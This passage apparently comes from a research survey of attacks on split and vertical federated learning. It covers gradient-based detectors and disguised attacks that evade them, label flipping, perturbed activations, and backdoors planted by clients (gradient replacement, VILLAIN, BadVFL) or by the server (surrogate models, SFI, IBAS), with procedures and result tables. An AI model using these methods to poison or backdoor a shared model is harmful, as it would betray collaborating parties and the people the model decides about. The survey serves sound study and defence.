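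On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CelebA, SplitSpy brought SplitGuard's scores into the range of honest training. SplitSpy's reconstructions of CIFAR-10 images had a mean squared error of at most 0.18, compared with 0.525 when SplitGuard stopped the original attack.

Fu and colleagues then proposed a detector that sends nothing false, so the server has no test to recognise. Gradients Scrutinizer only compares the gradients that the client receives anyway. When a server honestly trains a classifier, two examples with the same label tend to produce similar gradients, because both push the model towards the same answer. Suppose x₀ and x₁ have the same label and x₂ has a different one, and let g(x) be the gradient returned for x. The quantity of interest is the average of

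g(x₀)·g(x₁) − g(x₀)·g(x₂).

Fu and colleagues argue that this average is zero for a hijacking server, whose loss has no labels, and not zero for an honest one. The argument for zero isn't strict, because the discriminator may well respond differently to aeroplanes and cats even without labels, and the average then wouldn't be exactly zero. In practice the detector needs only a clear difference between the two kinds of server.

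At each step, the client computes the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction) for every pair of gradients in the batch. It then combines three measurements into one score:

- the gap between the average similarity of same-label pairs and that of different-label pairs;
- how far these averages stray over time from a smooth curve, since GAN training is usually less stable than training a classifier;
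- how much the two ranges of similarity overlap.

The detector starts at step 50 and judges ten steps at a time, so the earliest it can decide is step 59. It caught the original attack at that step on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNet, long before the server could reconstruct anything recognisable. On CIFAR-10 it also caught SplitSpy, as well as hijacking in split federated learning with 100 clients. Batches of 16 examples instead of 64 made the similarities noisier, but the detector still worked.

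Fu and colleagues also tested four attacks in which the server disguised its gradients to evade the detector. In one, the server sent a mixture of 80% honest and 20% hijacking gradients, and in another it alternated ten honest steps with ten hijacking steps. The other two made the hijacking loss depend on the labels, one by giving extra weight to the discriminator's output for the correct label and the other by feeding the labels into the GAN.

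The detector caught all four on all four datasets. Even with no detector present, the disguises made the reconstructions worse, raising the error on CIFAR-10 from 0.172 to between 0.185 and 0.284.

On MNIST and CelebA, the mixed gradients resembled honest ones at first, but the honest part shrank as the classifier learned, and the hijacking part dominated. A server that rescaled the two parts at every step might avoid detection for longer. Fu and colleagues also chose the detector's settings on Fashion-MNIST, using the hardest attack from a set that included the four disguised ones. The results therefore show that the detector can stop these four, but a disguise it wasn't tuned for could be harder to detect.

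*SplitOut* (Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023) tested a simpler detector against the same attacks. Before the real training, the client trains the whole network on 1% of its data, using a stand-in for the server's layers, and keeps the gradients as examples of honest ones. It then checks each gradient from the server with the local outlier factor, a standard method that compares how densely other points surround the gradient with how densely they surround its neighbours. If most of the last ten gradients are outliers, the client stops training.

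Over 100 runs per dataset, SplitOut detected every instance of the original attack and of SplitSpy within the first 1.3% of the epoch. It also detected at least 98% of the attacks that averaged in the honest loss. It raised no false alarms on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, but it falsely flagged 2% of honest runs on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. Both rates fell to zero when the client set aside more data.

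Erdoğan and colleagues acknowledge that an attack that begins after a period of honest training could cause problems for SplitOut and both earlier detectors. Honest gradients change during training, so those collected at the start are a poor guide to later ones. SplitOut also requires a client that can train a network roughly like the complete one. A hospital that splits a large language model because it can't hold the whole model can't do this.

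All three detectors were tested on image classifiers, where a batch contains many examples of a few classes. When a language model learns to predict the next token, the labels come from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. A same-label comparison would depend heavily on common words such as "the", and none of the three papers tested the detectors in this setting.

### Flipped labels

A dishonest client in the two-part split can also send false labels, and several researchers have studied this attack. In their studies, the attacker changes the labels in its stored data, though changing them in transit would have the same effect.

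In *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in SplitFed Learning*, Ismail and Shukla compared three ways for malicious clients to choose false labels. In the targeted attack, the clients relabel every example of one class as another fixed class, using the two classes that the model recognises best. The distance-based attack also relabels one class, but takes the new label from the training example farthest away in Euclidean distance. In the untargeted attack, the clients give all their examples the same label.

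In one experiment, five clients trained a small network with four convolutional and two dense layers to sort recorded heartbeats into five types. The dataset contained 26,490 heartbeats, half of them kept for testing. The table shows the accuracy when the clients held the first three layers.

| Malicious clients | Targeted | Distance-based | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.89% | 88.89% | 88.89% |
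| 1 of 5 | 87.42% | 79.77% | about 75% |
| 2 of 5 | 82.62% | 75.46% | 26.50% |

With two malicious clients in the untargeted attack, the model assigned most heartbeats to a single type. It correctly identified 98% of the heartbeats of that type, but only 11% of those it assigned to the type belonged there. This failure would be obvious in a monitoring system. The targeted and distance-based attacks are harder to notice because they leave overall accuracy much higher and concentrate the errors in particular types.

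MNIST digit classification was more resistant. Ten clients trained a network of ten dense layers, with the first two layers held by the clients. When four clients gave all their examples the same label, accuracy fell from 96.46% to 89.86%. With two malicious clients, it fell only to 95.92%.

Ismail and Shukla also found that the attacks did more damage when the clients held more layers, and suggest that this gives the attacker more room. But their attackers only change labels and otherwise train honestly, so extra layers give them no additional choices. A likelier reason is that the false labels then corrupt more of each malicious client's weights, which the fed server averages with the other clients' weights. The experiment tested only two cut positions per dataset, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

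Other work on label flipping used CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs. Shabbir and colleagues cite results in which recall, the share of a class's images that the model recognises, fell by 12.58% when 10% of clients were malicious and by 47.31% when half were.

Ismail and Shukla name a study by Gajbhiye, Singh and Gupta as the closest to their own. It compared the two versions of split federated learning and found version 2 less robust than version 1. A likely reason is that version 2 lacks the averaging that dilutes each client's effect on the server's layers in version 1.

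Ismail and Shukla tested no defence. Their results are also a poor guide to pretrained language models with billions of weights, because they used tiny six-layer networks trained from scratch on heartbeat data.

### Perturbed activations

A client that wants to lower accuracy can leave its labels alone and alter its activations. Shabbir and colleagues describe the general form of such an attack. The client looks for a perturbation ξ that moves the activations z as far as possible from their true values, while no single value changes by more than a limit ε:

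ξ* = arg max L_attack(z, z + ξ), subject to ‖ξ‖∞ ≤ ε.

L_attack is usually a Euclidean or cosine-based distance. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer instead minimises the distance between z + ξ and that answer's activations.

The cut-layer gradient g = ∂L/∂z points to where the loss rises fastest, so it gives an attacker a better direction than one chosen only to move far from z. The attacker could send z + ag, with a > 0, which is called gradient ascent. But the server returns g only after the client has sent its activations, so Smash Poisoning, an attack by Wu and colleagues, uses gradients from earlier steps. These should be a reasonable substitute when examples with the same label produce similar gradients, which is the property of honest training that Gradients Scrutinizer checks.

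But raising the loss doesn't always damage the model. The network in the earlier worked example has one weight on each side. If the label is changed to 2, the client's activation of 2 and the server's weight of 0.5 give a prediction of 1, which is too low. An honest step raises the server's weight to 0.7.

Here g is −0.5. If the attacker adds 2g, the server receives 1 instead of 2, and the loss rises from 0.5 to 1.125. The server's weight still moves in the right direction, to 0.65, so the attack only slows learning slightly. If the attacker adds 6g, the server receives −1 and lowers its weight to 0.25, which makes the model worse. A small perturbation with the correct label can act as just a harder training example, while a large one does real damage but is easier to spot.

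The usual remedy in federated learning is robust averaging, in which the server replaces the mean of the clients' weights with a statistic less sensitive to extreme values, such as the median. Early results suggested that split federated learning was fairly safe. In *Security Analysis of SplitFed Learning*, the strongest existing attacks on federated learning did less damage when clients held only part of the model, and this held across several models, datasets, cut positions and defences. But the attackers altered only the weights that clients upload for averaging, and the paper leaves perturbed activations to future work.

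A robust average at the fed server protects only the clients' layers. The main server's layers learn from activations and labels that never pass through that average, so a client can still tamper with them. MISA, a later attack on split federated learning, targets both parts of the model. In Xie and colleagues' experiment with digits, taking the median worsened the damage from altered activations.

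## Backdoors planted by a client through its activations (2020–2024)

To plant a backdoor, an attacker has to teach the model a link between the trigger and one chosen label. An attacker who controls the labels can easily do this by adding the trigger to any examples and giving them that label. A client in vertical split learning has no labels to change. In the earlier example of a bank and an online shop that build a credit-scoring model, suppose the shop wants certain people to get loans. The bank knows who repaid earlier loans, but the shop knows only what each person bought. If the shop adds the trigger to the records of people who defaulted, the bank's layers will learn to associate the trigger with default.

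Researchers have tried two alternatives. The shop could train its own layers as if those people had repaid, or it could work out which customers did repay and add the trigger only to them.

### Replacing the gradient

Liu, Yi and Chen (2020), in *Backdoor attacks and defenses in feature-partitioned collaborative learning*, took the first approach. In their simplest system, the party with the labels has no trainable layers. Each of the other parties outputs one number per class, and the label holder adds these up and converts the totals into probabilities with the softmax function. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient it returns for class j is

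g_j = p_j − 1 if j is the correct class, and g_j = p_j otherwise,

where p_j is the predicted probability of class j. Only the correct class has a negative value, so the gradient gives the label away. For example, if three classes have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the second is correct, the client receives (0.2, −0.5, 0.3). An attacker who wants the first class adds 1 to the second value and subtracts 1 from the first, which gives (−0.8, 0.5, 0.3). This is exactly the gradient it would have received if the first class had been correct. The attacker's layers then learn from a false label, although the real label never changed.

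The label holder can stop this leak by adding a trainable layer, because the returned gradient then no longer has one value per class. For this case, Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows at least one record with the target label. The attacker saves the gradient it receives for this record, g_rec. For each record with the trigger, it replaces the true gradient with γg_rec, where γ is an amplification factor, before updating its weights. This pushes the activations of triggered records in a direction that favors the target class.

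However, the label holder's new layer trains on these unusual activations together with the correct labels, so it can learn to give the correct answer anyway. To prevent this, the attacker sends random vectors for triggered records during training, and sends its layers' real activations for those records only once the model is in use.

Liu and colleagues tested the attack with two parties that held features and a third that held the labels. On MNIST, each of the two held half of every image, and the trigger was four white pixels, which appeared in the attacker's half of 600 of the 60,000 training images. On NUS-WIDE, a dataset of images with accompanying text, the attacker held the text features. The trigger was a feature that occurred naturally in 152 of the 60,000 training records. The attacker wanted the label "buildings" for all 152 records, but only three of them had it.

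The model learned the backdoor and stayed accurate on ordinary records when the label holder had no trainable layer. Adding one stopped the backdoor on MNIST but not on NUS-WIDE. It also raised accuracy on ordinary records, from 95.7% to 97.1% on MNIST and from 88.5% to 88.7% on NUS-WIDE, so the label holder has little reason to leave it out.

### Finding records that already have the right label

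The second approach leaves every label correct, so the attacker must put its trigger only on records of the target class. It first has to find them. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *VILLAIN*, start from a single known record of that class, with activation z_t, and use the server's gradients to find others. To test record i, the attacker does the following:

1. It sends the record's true activation and notes the length of the returned gradient, ‖g_i‖.
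2. The next time the record comes up, it sends z_t instead and notes the new length, ‖ĝ_i‖.
3. It assigns the record to the target class if ‖ĝ_i‖ / ‖g_i‖ ≤ θ and ‖g_i‖ ≤ μ, where θ and μ are thresholds.

A larger error generally produces a longer gradient. The bank's prediction hardly changes if the shop replaces one repaying customer's activation with another's, but if the shop puts that same activation into a defaulter's record, the prediction moves away from the label and the gradient grows. The second condition excludes records that the model already got wrong, because their gradients may be long whichever activation the attacker sends.

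The test works only once the model has learned something, so the attacker waits for several epochs. Testing every record would disturb training, so the attacker trains a small classifier on its own activations to pick likely candidates, and improves it with the results of each test. To avoid sending the same z_t repeatedly, the attacker chooses at random from activations it has already assigned to the target class.

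On six datasets, 90% to 96% of the records that VILLAIN assigned to the target class belonged to it. On CIFAR-10, 96.1% did, compared with 76.4% for the better of two earlier methods by Chong Fu, Xuhong Zhang and others.

### VILLAIN's trigger

The attacker then adds a trigger to the activations of the records it has found:

z′ = z + M ⊗ βΔ, with Δ = (δ, δ, −δ, −δ, δ, δ, −δ, −δ, …).

M is a mask with a 1 at each position where the trigger goes and a 0 elsewhere, ⊗ multiplies two vectors position by position, and β sets the trigger's strength. The attacker chooses the positions where its activations vary most between records, and δ is the average standard deviation at those positions. A shift of this size is harder to notice among values that already vary a lot.

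Before it starts adding triggers, the attacker uses a high learning rate for its own layers, which makes the model rely more on the attacker's features. When it adds triggers during training, it randomly leaves out some positions of the mask and varies the trigger's strength, so the server's layers learn to respond to a range of similar patterns rather than one exact vector. When the attacker later uses the backdoor, it adds the full trigger without randomness.

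Bai and colleagues tested VILLAIN with two participants, each holding half the features. The attacker added the trigger to 1% of its activations and reached success rates between 92.8% and 100% on four image datasets and two financial ones. The paper reports that ordinary accuracy fell by less than 1%, but its figures for CIFAR-10 show a fall from 79.3% to 77.7%. Accuracy rose on four of the other five datasets and fell by at most 0.3 points on the fifth.

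The design of the trigger seems to matter more than accurate label inference. When VILLAIN's label inference was combined with a fixed pattern that overwrote part of the activation, the attack succeeded only 23.7% of the time on CIFAR-10. VILLAIN's trigger reached 79.0% even with an older inference method that was right about only 68.1% of the records it selected. VILLAIN's trigger was added to the activation instead of overwriting it, and it also included randomness, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences.

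### Replacing the whole activation

Overwriting can also work if the attacker chooses the replacement well. In *Backdoor Attack Against Split Neural Network-Based Vertical Federated Learning* (2023), the client replaces its entire activation with a trigger vector for only a few target-class records. The other party holds the labels and some features of its own, and its layers learn to associate the vector with the target class regardless of those features. Once the model is in use, the client can send the same vector for any record to steer the prediction toward the target class. Across four datasets, the success rate was as high as 94%, with a negligible effect on ordinary accuracy.

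Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, compared nine attacks, including BackSplitVFL, which appears to be their name for this one. They note that it needs several records known to belong to the target class, whereas VILLAIN needs one. *Backdoor Attack on Vertical Federated Graph Neural Network Learning* describes an attack that needs four such records and targets networks that learn from linked records, such as people and their contacts.

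### Triggers in the client's own data

Two attacks published in 2023 share the name BadVFL. Both poison the client's data rather than its activations, but the client still needs to know which records to change.

In *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning* (2023), Xuan, Chen and colleagues infer the labels from gradients and need one known record from the target class. The attack in *BadVFL* (2023) infers the labels from the client's activations and, according to Zhao and colleagues, requires knowledge of all the classes. It then adds an optimised perturbation to some of the client's training data. Several dishonest clients can also work together by voting on the label of each record and each adding part of the trigger.

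*VFLIP* (2024), which presents a later filter against VILLAIN, describes a BadVFL attack that works around the fixed labels in another way. The client takes a target-class record, replaces its own features with features from a record of another class, and adds the trigger. The label is still correct for the person or image, but the client's features no longer match it. This presumably forces the model to rely more on the trigger.

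Bai and colleagues also tried putting VILLAIN's trigger in the input instead of the activations. Small triggers succeeded more than 98% of the time on five datasets, but ImageNette, a set of larger photographs, needed a much bigger trigger. Zhao and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack on satellite images and found that those altering activations consistently did better, whether the model had two parties or sixteen. They suggest that a trigger in the input weakens as it passes through the client's layers.

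### The attacker's share of the features

VILLAIN is much less effective when the attacker holds only a small part of each record. The table gives Bai and colleagues' results with the features divided equally among participants.

| Participants | Attacker's share | Correct label inferences, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 96.1% | 98.7% | 100% |
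| 4 | 1/4 | 91.2% | 98.6% | 100% |
| 8 | 1/8 | 72.3% | 65.6% | 94.9% |
| 16 | 1/16 | 65.4% | 23.6% | 87.2% |

An attacker with a smaller share of the features infers labels less accurately and has less influence on the prediction. The loss of influence is probably the more serious problem on CIFAR-10. When the attacker held half the features and 68.1% of its label inferences were correct, VILLAIN's trigger succeeded 79.0% of the time. When the attacker held a sixteenth of the features and nearly as many inferences were correct, the trigger succeeded only 23.6% of the time.

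Supplying only a small share of the server's input doesn't always stop a client from planting a backdoor, though. In Zhao and colleagues' satellite experiment, 16 parties supplied equal parts of the input, and BackSplitVFL still succeeded every time. It also lowered ordinary accuracy from 66.8% to 57.2%, a drop that the active party might notice.

### Does the attacker know any labels?

Liu and colleagues consider it fairly easy to learn the label of one record. Zhao and colleagues disagree, pointing out that the active party doesn't have to tell the others what the model predicts or even how many classes it has. If a client knows nothing about the task, none of the nine attacks is feasible.

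That condition is probably too strict for many collaborations. A shop that supplies purchase records to a bank can guess that the bank will use them to assess borrowers. One of the shop's employees could take out a loan from the bank and repay it, which would give the shop a record with a known label. A client would find it much harder to obtain examples of every class, or of a rare disease.

Zhao and colleagues also outline how an attacker might work without knowing any labels. The attacker would sort the training records into groups that seem to share a class, give each group its own trigger, and try the triggers on the finished model to see what each one does. To do this, the attacker must be able to observe the model's answers. Multiple triggers also interfere with one another. When BackSplitVFL attacked all the classes of satellite image at once, it succeeded every time for the largest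 class and failed for all the others.

Mistakes in the labels can also weaken an attack. In tests of LFBA, another attack that infers labels from gradients, reducing label quality by 20% lowered the success rate by more than 25% on Vehicle, a tabular dataset. On the satellite images, LFBA failed even with perfect labels.

### The same attacks under common conditions

The success rates in the original papers are hard to compare because they come from different networks and training settings. Zhao and colleagues ran all nine attacks in the same system. They used CIFAR-10, which researchers have to divide artificially, and five datasets whose features come from naturally separate sources. The table shows four of the attacks, with success rates averaged over all target classes. The third column gives the score of a model that always predicts the same class, with or without a trigger.

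| Dataset | Parties | Always the same class | BackSplitVFL | VILLAIN | BadVFL | BadVFL (Xuan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 10% | 88.0% | 10.0% | 15.5% | 57.2% |
| Satellite | 16 | 25% | 100% | 15.1% | 7.9% | 26.2% |
| KUHAR | 2 | 5.6% | 72.1% | 0.04% | 5.3% | 6.8% |
| PTB-XL | 3 | 20% | 98.8% | 26.3% | 20.4% | 73.6% |
| Vehicle | 2 | 33.3% | 87.6% | 40.9% | 36.6% | 93.3% |
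| NUS-WIDE | 5 | 50% | 82.0% | 55.3% | 49.9% | 99.2% |

VILLAIN scored 10.0% on CIFAR-10, far below the 98.7% that Bai and colleagues reported and no better than always predicting one class. It also reduced ordinary accuracy more, from 76.5% to 71.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.9% to 12.4% on KUHAR. Training seems to have gone wrong without producing a working backdoor.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the common settings, and say that even a different optimiser or number of layers can change the result. But Bai and colleagues had varied the server's network from three to seven layers, and VILLAIN's success rate on CIFAR-10 never fell below 96.8%. The learning rate is another possible cause, since VILLAIN depends on raising it at one stage and lowering it at another. Until someone finds the cause, neither figure is a reliable estimate of how VILLAIN would perform in a new system.

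BackSplitVFL did much better, but its false activations were easy to recognise. It limits their size to the largest values found in honest activations, and values that large are rare. For each attack, Zhao and colleagues measured how well a simple score separated false activations from honest ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The result was close to 1 for successful attacks and about 0.6 to 0.7 for attacks that succeeded less than 20% of the time.

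### Using the backdoor after training

VILLAIN and the trigger-vector attack use activation triggers, so they work only if the client still takes part when the model makes a prediction. The bank can remove the trigger by removing the shop, but it then loses the shop's features. Zhao and colleagues note that the bank would typically have to rebuild the whole system.

In Liu and colleagues' NUS-WIDE experiment, the trigger was in the input, so any record with the chosen text feature would set off the backdoor. Similarly, a loan applicant might qualify by buying a particular product from the shop. The attacker's layers still have to process the record, but the attacker doesn't have to do anything at that point.

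A client that is present at prediction could also simply send the activation of a customer the bank is known to have approved, without tampering during training. But the bank's own features might still lead to a refusal, whereas a backdoor trains the bank's layers to ignore them.

### Noise and compressed gradients

Label inference relies on the returned gradients, so the server can try to make them less informative by adding noise, or by sending only the largest values and setting the rest to zero. Bai and colleagues tried both defenses against VILLAIN. In the table, a smaller ε means more noise and stronger privacy.

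| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Correct label inferences | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, ε = 10 | 96.4% | 75.8% |
| Noise, ε = 5 | 91.2% | 64.1% |
| Noise, ε = 1 | 68.4% | 53.8% |
| Noise, ε = 0.5 | 20.9% | 26.5% |
| Largest 80% of values kept | 91.6% | 73.3% |
| Largest 50% kept | 86.7% | 66.4% |
| Largest 30% kept | 80.5% | 52.0% |
| Largest 15% kept | 17.1% | 15.1% |

No setting both stops the inference and leaves the model useful. Compression does little to prevent the inference because VILLAIN needs only the length of the gradient, which depends mostly on the gradient's largest values.

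Liu and colleagues had more success using compression to defend against gradient replacement. On NUS-WIDE, with a trainable layer at the label holder, compression weakened the backdoor without reducing ordinary accuracy. The label holder saved the small values it left out so they could contribute to later updates, which may explain why accuracy did not fall. Noise with a variance above 0.05 also weakened the backdoor but reduced the model's accuracy.

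The server can also disturb the activations it receives. When Bai and colleagues added noise to them, ordinary accuracy fell faster than VILLAIN's success rate. Blending each value with its neighbours had a similar effect. At the strongest setting on MNIST, ordinary accuracy fell from 96.2% to 37.9%, while the attack still succeeded 91.9% of the time.

The effect of noisy gradients depended heavily on the dataset, according to Zhao and colleagues' averages over all nine attacks. On Vehicle, noisy gradients reduced the average attack success rate from 73.7% to 57.2% and lowered ordinary accuracy by one percentage point. On PTB-XL, they reduced the success rate from 49.5% to 24.4%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 41.9% to 14.2%, below the 20% expected from guessing at random among the five classes.

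## Backdoors planted by the server (2023–2025)

A server in split learning controls most of the training, but it lacks two things that attackers normally use to plant a backdoor: inputs to add a trigger to, and knowledge of the client's layers, which process the trigger before the server's layers do. An attacker who controls the server may still want a trigger that works on inputs. For example, a company might rent its servers to a bank that is training a face-recognition system, which the bank later runs on its own computers. A company employee who had planted a backdoor could then get past the camera by wearing a particular pair of glasses.

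In the notation used earlier, the attacker needs f_s(f_c(x + τ)) = y*. The server controls f_s, so it could find out what f_c does to the trigger and train its own layers to recognise the result. It could also use the gradients it returns to change f_c until the trigger produces activations that f_s recognises. In early 2023, the evidence suggested a server would usually fail. By 2025, two attacks had reached success rates above 90% on CIFAR-10.

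### Two attempts that mostly failed

Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek (2023), in *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning*, tried two attacks on the two-part split. Their server receives the labels, knows the structure of the client's layers, and has as much data of its own as each client.

In one attack, the server trains a surrogate client alongside the real one. The surrogate has the same structure as the client's layers but different starting weights, and half of its training images carry the trigger. The server combines the two losses:

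L = α L_client + (1 − α) L_surrogate.

A smaller α gives more weight to the backdoor. Tajalli and colleagues intended the combined loss to influence both clients. But L_surrogate doesn't depend on the real client's activations z, so if the server differentiates the combined loss with respect to z, the second term disappears:

∂L/∂z = α ∂L_client/∂z.

The real client then receives a smaller version of its ordinary gradient. The poisoned images affect it indirectly, by changing the server's weights.

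In the other attack, the server alters the client's activations. It first trains two complete networks on its own data, a clean one on unmodified images and a poisoned one on images that all carry the trigger. It then trains an autoencoder to turn the clean network's activations for an unmodified image into the poisoned network's activations for the same image with the trigger. During the real training, the server passes half of the client's activations through this autoencoder before its own layers process them. It returns the gradient with respect to the autoencoder's output, as if the client had produced that output.

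The trigger was an 8-by-8 square of random pixels, which covers about 8% of an MNIST image. The surrogate client worked best on MNIST. Success rates there were above 90% in some settings for LeNet, a small image network, and up to 100% for StripNet, a slightly larger one. The best success rates for StripNet on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 were 78.6% and 78.7%, both with the fewest layers on the client. Most other settings on these two datasets failed. Attacks on a ResNet nearly always failed, even on MNIST.

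The autoencoder was less effective. Its success rate was close to zero in most cases, below the 10% expected from guessing, while accuracy on clean images hardly changed. Tajalli and colleagues concluded that split learning is highly resistant to backdoors planted by the server.

### Why they expected the server to fail

Tajalli and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. To update a weight, the client multiplies the gradient that reaches the layer by the layer's input. An image with the trigger would give the layer a different input, so the same gradient would produce a different update. To correct for this, the server would have to rescale the gradient by the ratio of the two inputs, but it can't see either one.

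A layer with two inputs shows why this argument is strong. The client computes h = wx + ut, where w and u are weights, x is an ordinary pixel, and t is a pixel that is bright only when the trigger is present. After each step, the client sets u ← u − 0.1gt, where g is the gradient the server returns. None of the client's images contains the trigger, so t is always 0 and u never changes, whatever the value of g.

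But u may not need to change. If it starts at a random value such as 0.3, a bright trigger pixel with t = 1 adds 0.3 to h. In a layer with many outputs, the trigger produces a pattern of these shifts, and the server can train its own layers to recognise that pattern. Real image networks also apply the same small filters across the whole image, so ordinary images do change the weights that later process the trigger. The argument shows that the server can't exactly reproduce a poisoned client's updates, but the server doesn't need to do that to plant a backdoor.

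Tajalli and colleagues suspected that, on MNIST, a few client layers may preserve the trigger well enough to activate a backdoor in the server's layers, even if the client never learned the backdoor. They repeated the attack on the handwritten letters A to J and got almost the same results as with digits. Cutting the MNIST training set to 10,000 images made no difference, while Fashion-MNIST remained difficult to attack even with only five classes. This suggests that simple images made the attack easier. The size of the trigger also mattered, since a 4-by-4 square reached at most 30% on MNIST.

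Simple images can't be the whole explanation, because the ResNet resisted the attack on the same digits. Another likely problem is that the attack didn't make the surrogate and the client represent images in the same way. If the surrogate arranges its outputs in a different order from the client, a server that learns the trigger from the surrogate may not recognise it in the client's activations. The autoencoder has the same weakness, because it learns from two networks that the attacker trained separately. The later attacks all try to make the surrogate's and the client's representations match.

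### Pulling the client towards a backdoored model

*How to backdoor split learning* (2023) does this with the feature-space hijacking described earlier. The server trains a surrogate, which the paper calls a shadow model, on public images similar to the client's, some of them with the trigger. Erdoğan and colleagues give the losses. Let f̃ be the surrogate, x̃ a public image and ỹ its label. Let b be 1 if the image has the trigger and 0 otherwise. The surrogate learns from

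L_main = ℓ(f_m(f̃(x̃)), ỹ) and L_aux = ℓ(f_a(f̃(x̃)), b).

Here f_m is a classifier for the original task, and f_a is an auxiliary model that only detects whether the trigger is present. The auxiliary loss makes the surrogate represent triggered images very differently from clean ones. The server then uses a discriminator to make the client's activations resemble the surrogate's, as in the original hijacking attack. The backdoor works if this resemblance extends to triggered images, which the client never sees in training.

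The paper reports high attack accuracy and no harm to the main task. However, the client's gradients come from the discriminator, not from the task the client agreed to train. Accuracy on that task therefore depends on how well the surrogate learned it, and *IBAS* (Xi, Peng and Tang, 2025) reports that a small public dataset significantly reduces that accuracy.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues, in *Chronic Poisoning* (2024), tried to preserve that accuracy by starting with honest training. They call their method SFI, after its three stages:

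1. **Steal.** The client and server train normally. Between clients' turns, the server freezes its own layers and trains the surrogate and auxiliary model on ℓ(f_s(f̃(x̃)), ỹ) and ℓ(f_a(f̃(x̃)), b). If x̃ carries the trigger, ỹ is the attacker's target label.
2. **Finetune.** The server trains f̃, f_s and f_a together with the same two losses. The clients take no part.
3. **Implant.** The server freezes f̃ and f_s. It trains a discriminator D and sends the client gradients from two losses, log(1 − D(f_c(x))) and the honest loss ℓ(f_s(f_c(x)), y).

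The first stage freezes the server's layers, which have already learned from the real client, so the surrogate learns to produce activations that those layers can process. The backdoor is still weak because f_s does not train on the trigger until the second stage. In the third stage, the discriminator pulls the client towards the surrogate, while the honest loss keeps the client useful for its own task.

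The server needs far fewer images than the clients, who together held 47,500 to 59,500. The table gives results for a ResNet18 cut after its first block of layers, with a white square as the trigger.

| Dataset | Attacker's images | Clean accuracy without attack | Clean accuracy with attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 500 | 99.1% | 94.3% | 92.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,250 | 92.6% | 87.5% | 97.4% |
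| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 93.9% | 88.2% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,500 | 56.1% | 51.4% | 91.2% |

(The paper also gives the number of Fashion-MNIST images as 750.) The attack noticeably harms the main task, although Yu and colleagues call the effect limited. On MNIST, the share of digits that the model gets wrong rises from 0.9% to 5.7%. The attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 depends on the true and target classes, and falls to 52% for one combination.

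Tajalli and colleagues' surrogate-client attack generally worked best when the client held few layers, but SFI succeeded more often on all four datasets when the client held an extra block. On CIFAR-10, its success rate rose from 86.8% to 91.8%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the extra layers give the client more room to represent the trigger. This fits the idea that the discriminator changes the client's layers, while the surrogate-client attack mostly relied on the trigger passing through them intact.

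The auxiliary model also raised the success rate on MNIST by about eight percentage points. When clients held different mixes of classes, training became less stable, and performance fell more on the main task than on the backdoor.

### Copying the client with a parrot model

In Xi and colleagues' attack, the server trains a surrogate, which they call a parrot model, much as in SFI's first stage. The attack uses no discriminator. After each epoch of honest training, the server freezes its own layers and trains the parrot on public images with their correct labels. If the parrot's activations work well with the server's layers, they probably resemble the client's.

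If the server does not know how many layers the client has, it trains several parrots of increasing depth and compares their losses. The loss falls with each added layer until the parrot is about as deep as the client, and then levels off.

Once the parrot is ready, the server gives it public images with the trigger. It replaces a few of the client's activations with the parrot's outputs, and changes the corresponding labels to y*. Let I be the set of replaced examples in a batch of N, and p_i(y) the probability that the model gives to label y for example i. The server minimises

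L_attack = −(1/N) [ Σ_{i in I} log p_i(y*) + Σ_{i not in I} log p_i(y_i) ].

The first sum trains the model on the backdoor, and the second trains it on the intended task. In most experiments, the server replaced only one activation in each batch of 32.

The server had 10,000 public images from CIFAR-10 and the clients had 40,000. Xi and colleagues tested four triggers developed for ordinary data poisoning. BadNet adds a small patch, SIG adds a faint wave pattern over the whole image, Blended adds a second image at low strength, and WaNet bends the image slightly. They also reran the earlier server attacks and compared them with ordinary data poisoning. Each cell shows clean accuracy followed by attack success, in per cent. Without an attack, accuracy was 87.2%.

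| Trigger | Data poisoning | Surrogate client | Autoencoder | Chronic Poisoning | IBAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 86.2 / 99.1 | 80.4 / 11.9 | 10.5 / 92.4 | 38.7 / 83.8 | 86.2 / 96.9 |
| SIG | 85.5 / 98.7 | 81.7 / 17.6 | 11.1 / 56.3 | 39.5 / 86.4 | 86.3 / 98.6 |
| Blended | 84.5 / 98.9 | 80.8 / 14.6 | 12.4 / 45.0 | 56.9 / 89.9 | 85.1 / 84.3 |
| WaNet | 84.8 / 99.9 | 65.3 / 2.6 | 12.9 / 80.3 | 10.0 / 100 | 84.2 / 77.9 |

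With BadNet and SIG, IBAS did nearly as well as an attacker who could poison the training data. (Another table in the paper gives 86.9% instead of 96.9% for BadNet, apparently for the same experiment.)

The columns for the older attacks are less reliable. A model that always gives the target label would have 10% accuracy and a 100% attack success rate, exactly the result for Chronic Poisoning with WaNet. Yu and colleagues kept 88.2% accuracy with the deeper cut in their own CIFAR-10 experiments. The autoencoder results also contradict those of Tajalli and colleagues, who found high clean accuracy and almost no successful attacks. Xi and colleagues don't explain either difference.

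Their experiment with different parrots gives better evidence of why IBAS works. The client had three convolutional layers. With the BadNet trigger, the success rate was 14.1% when the parrot had one convolutional layer, 94.3% when it had two and 96.9% when it had three. With WaNet, the rate was 2.5% with two layers and 84.3% with three. The server replaced activations the same way each time, so the differences came from how well the parrot copied the client's layers.

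Xi and colleagues report success rates of nearly 90% with only 2,000 public images. The attack still worked well when the server replaced one activation in 128. It succeeded whether it began at the start of training or after ten epochs.

### Does the client's part learn the backdoor?

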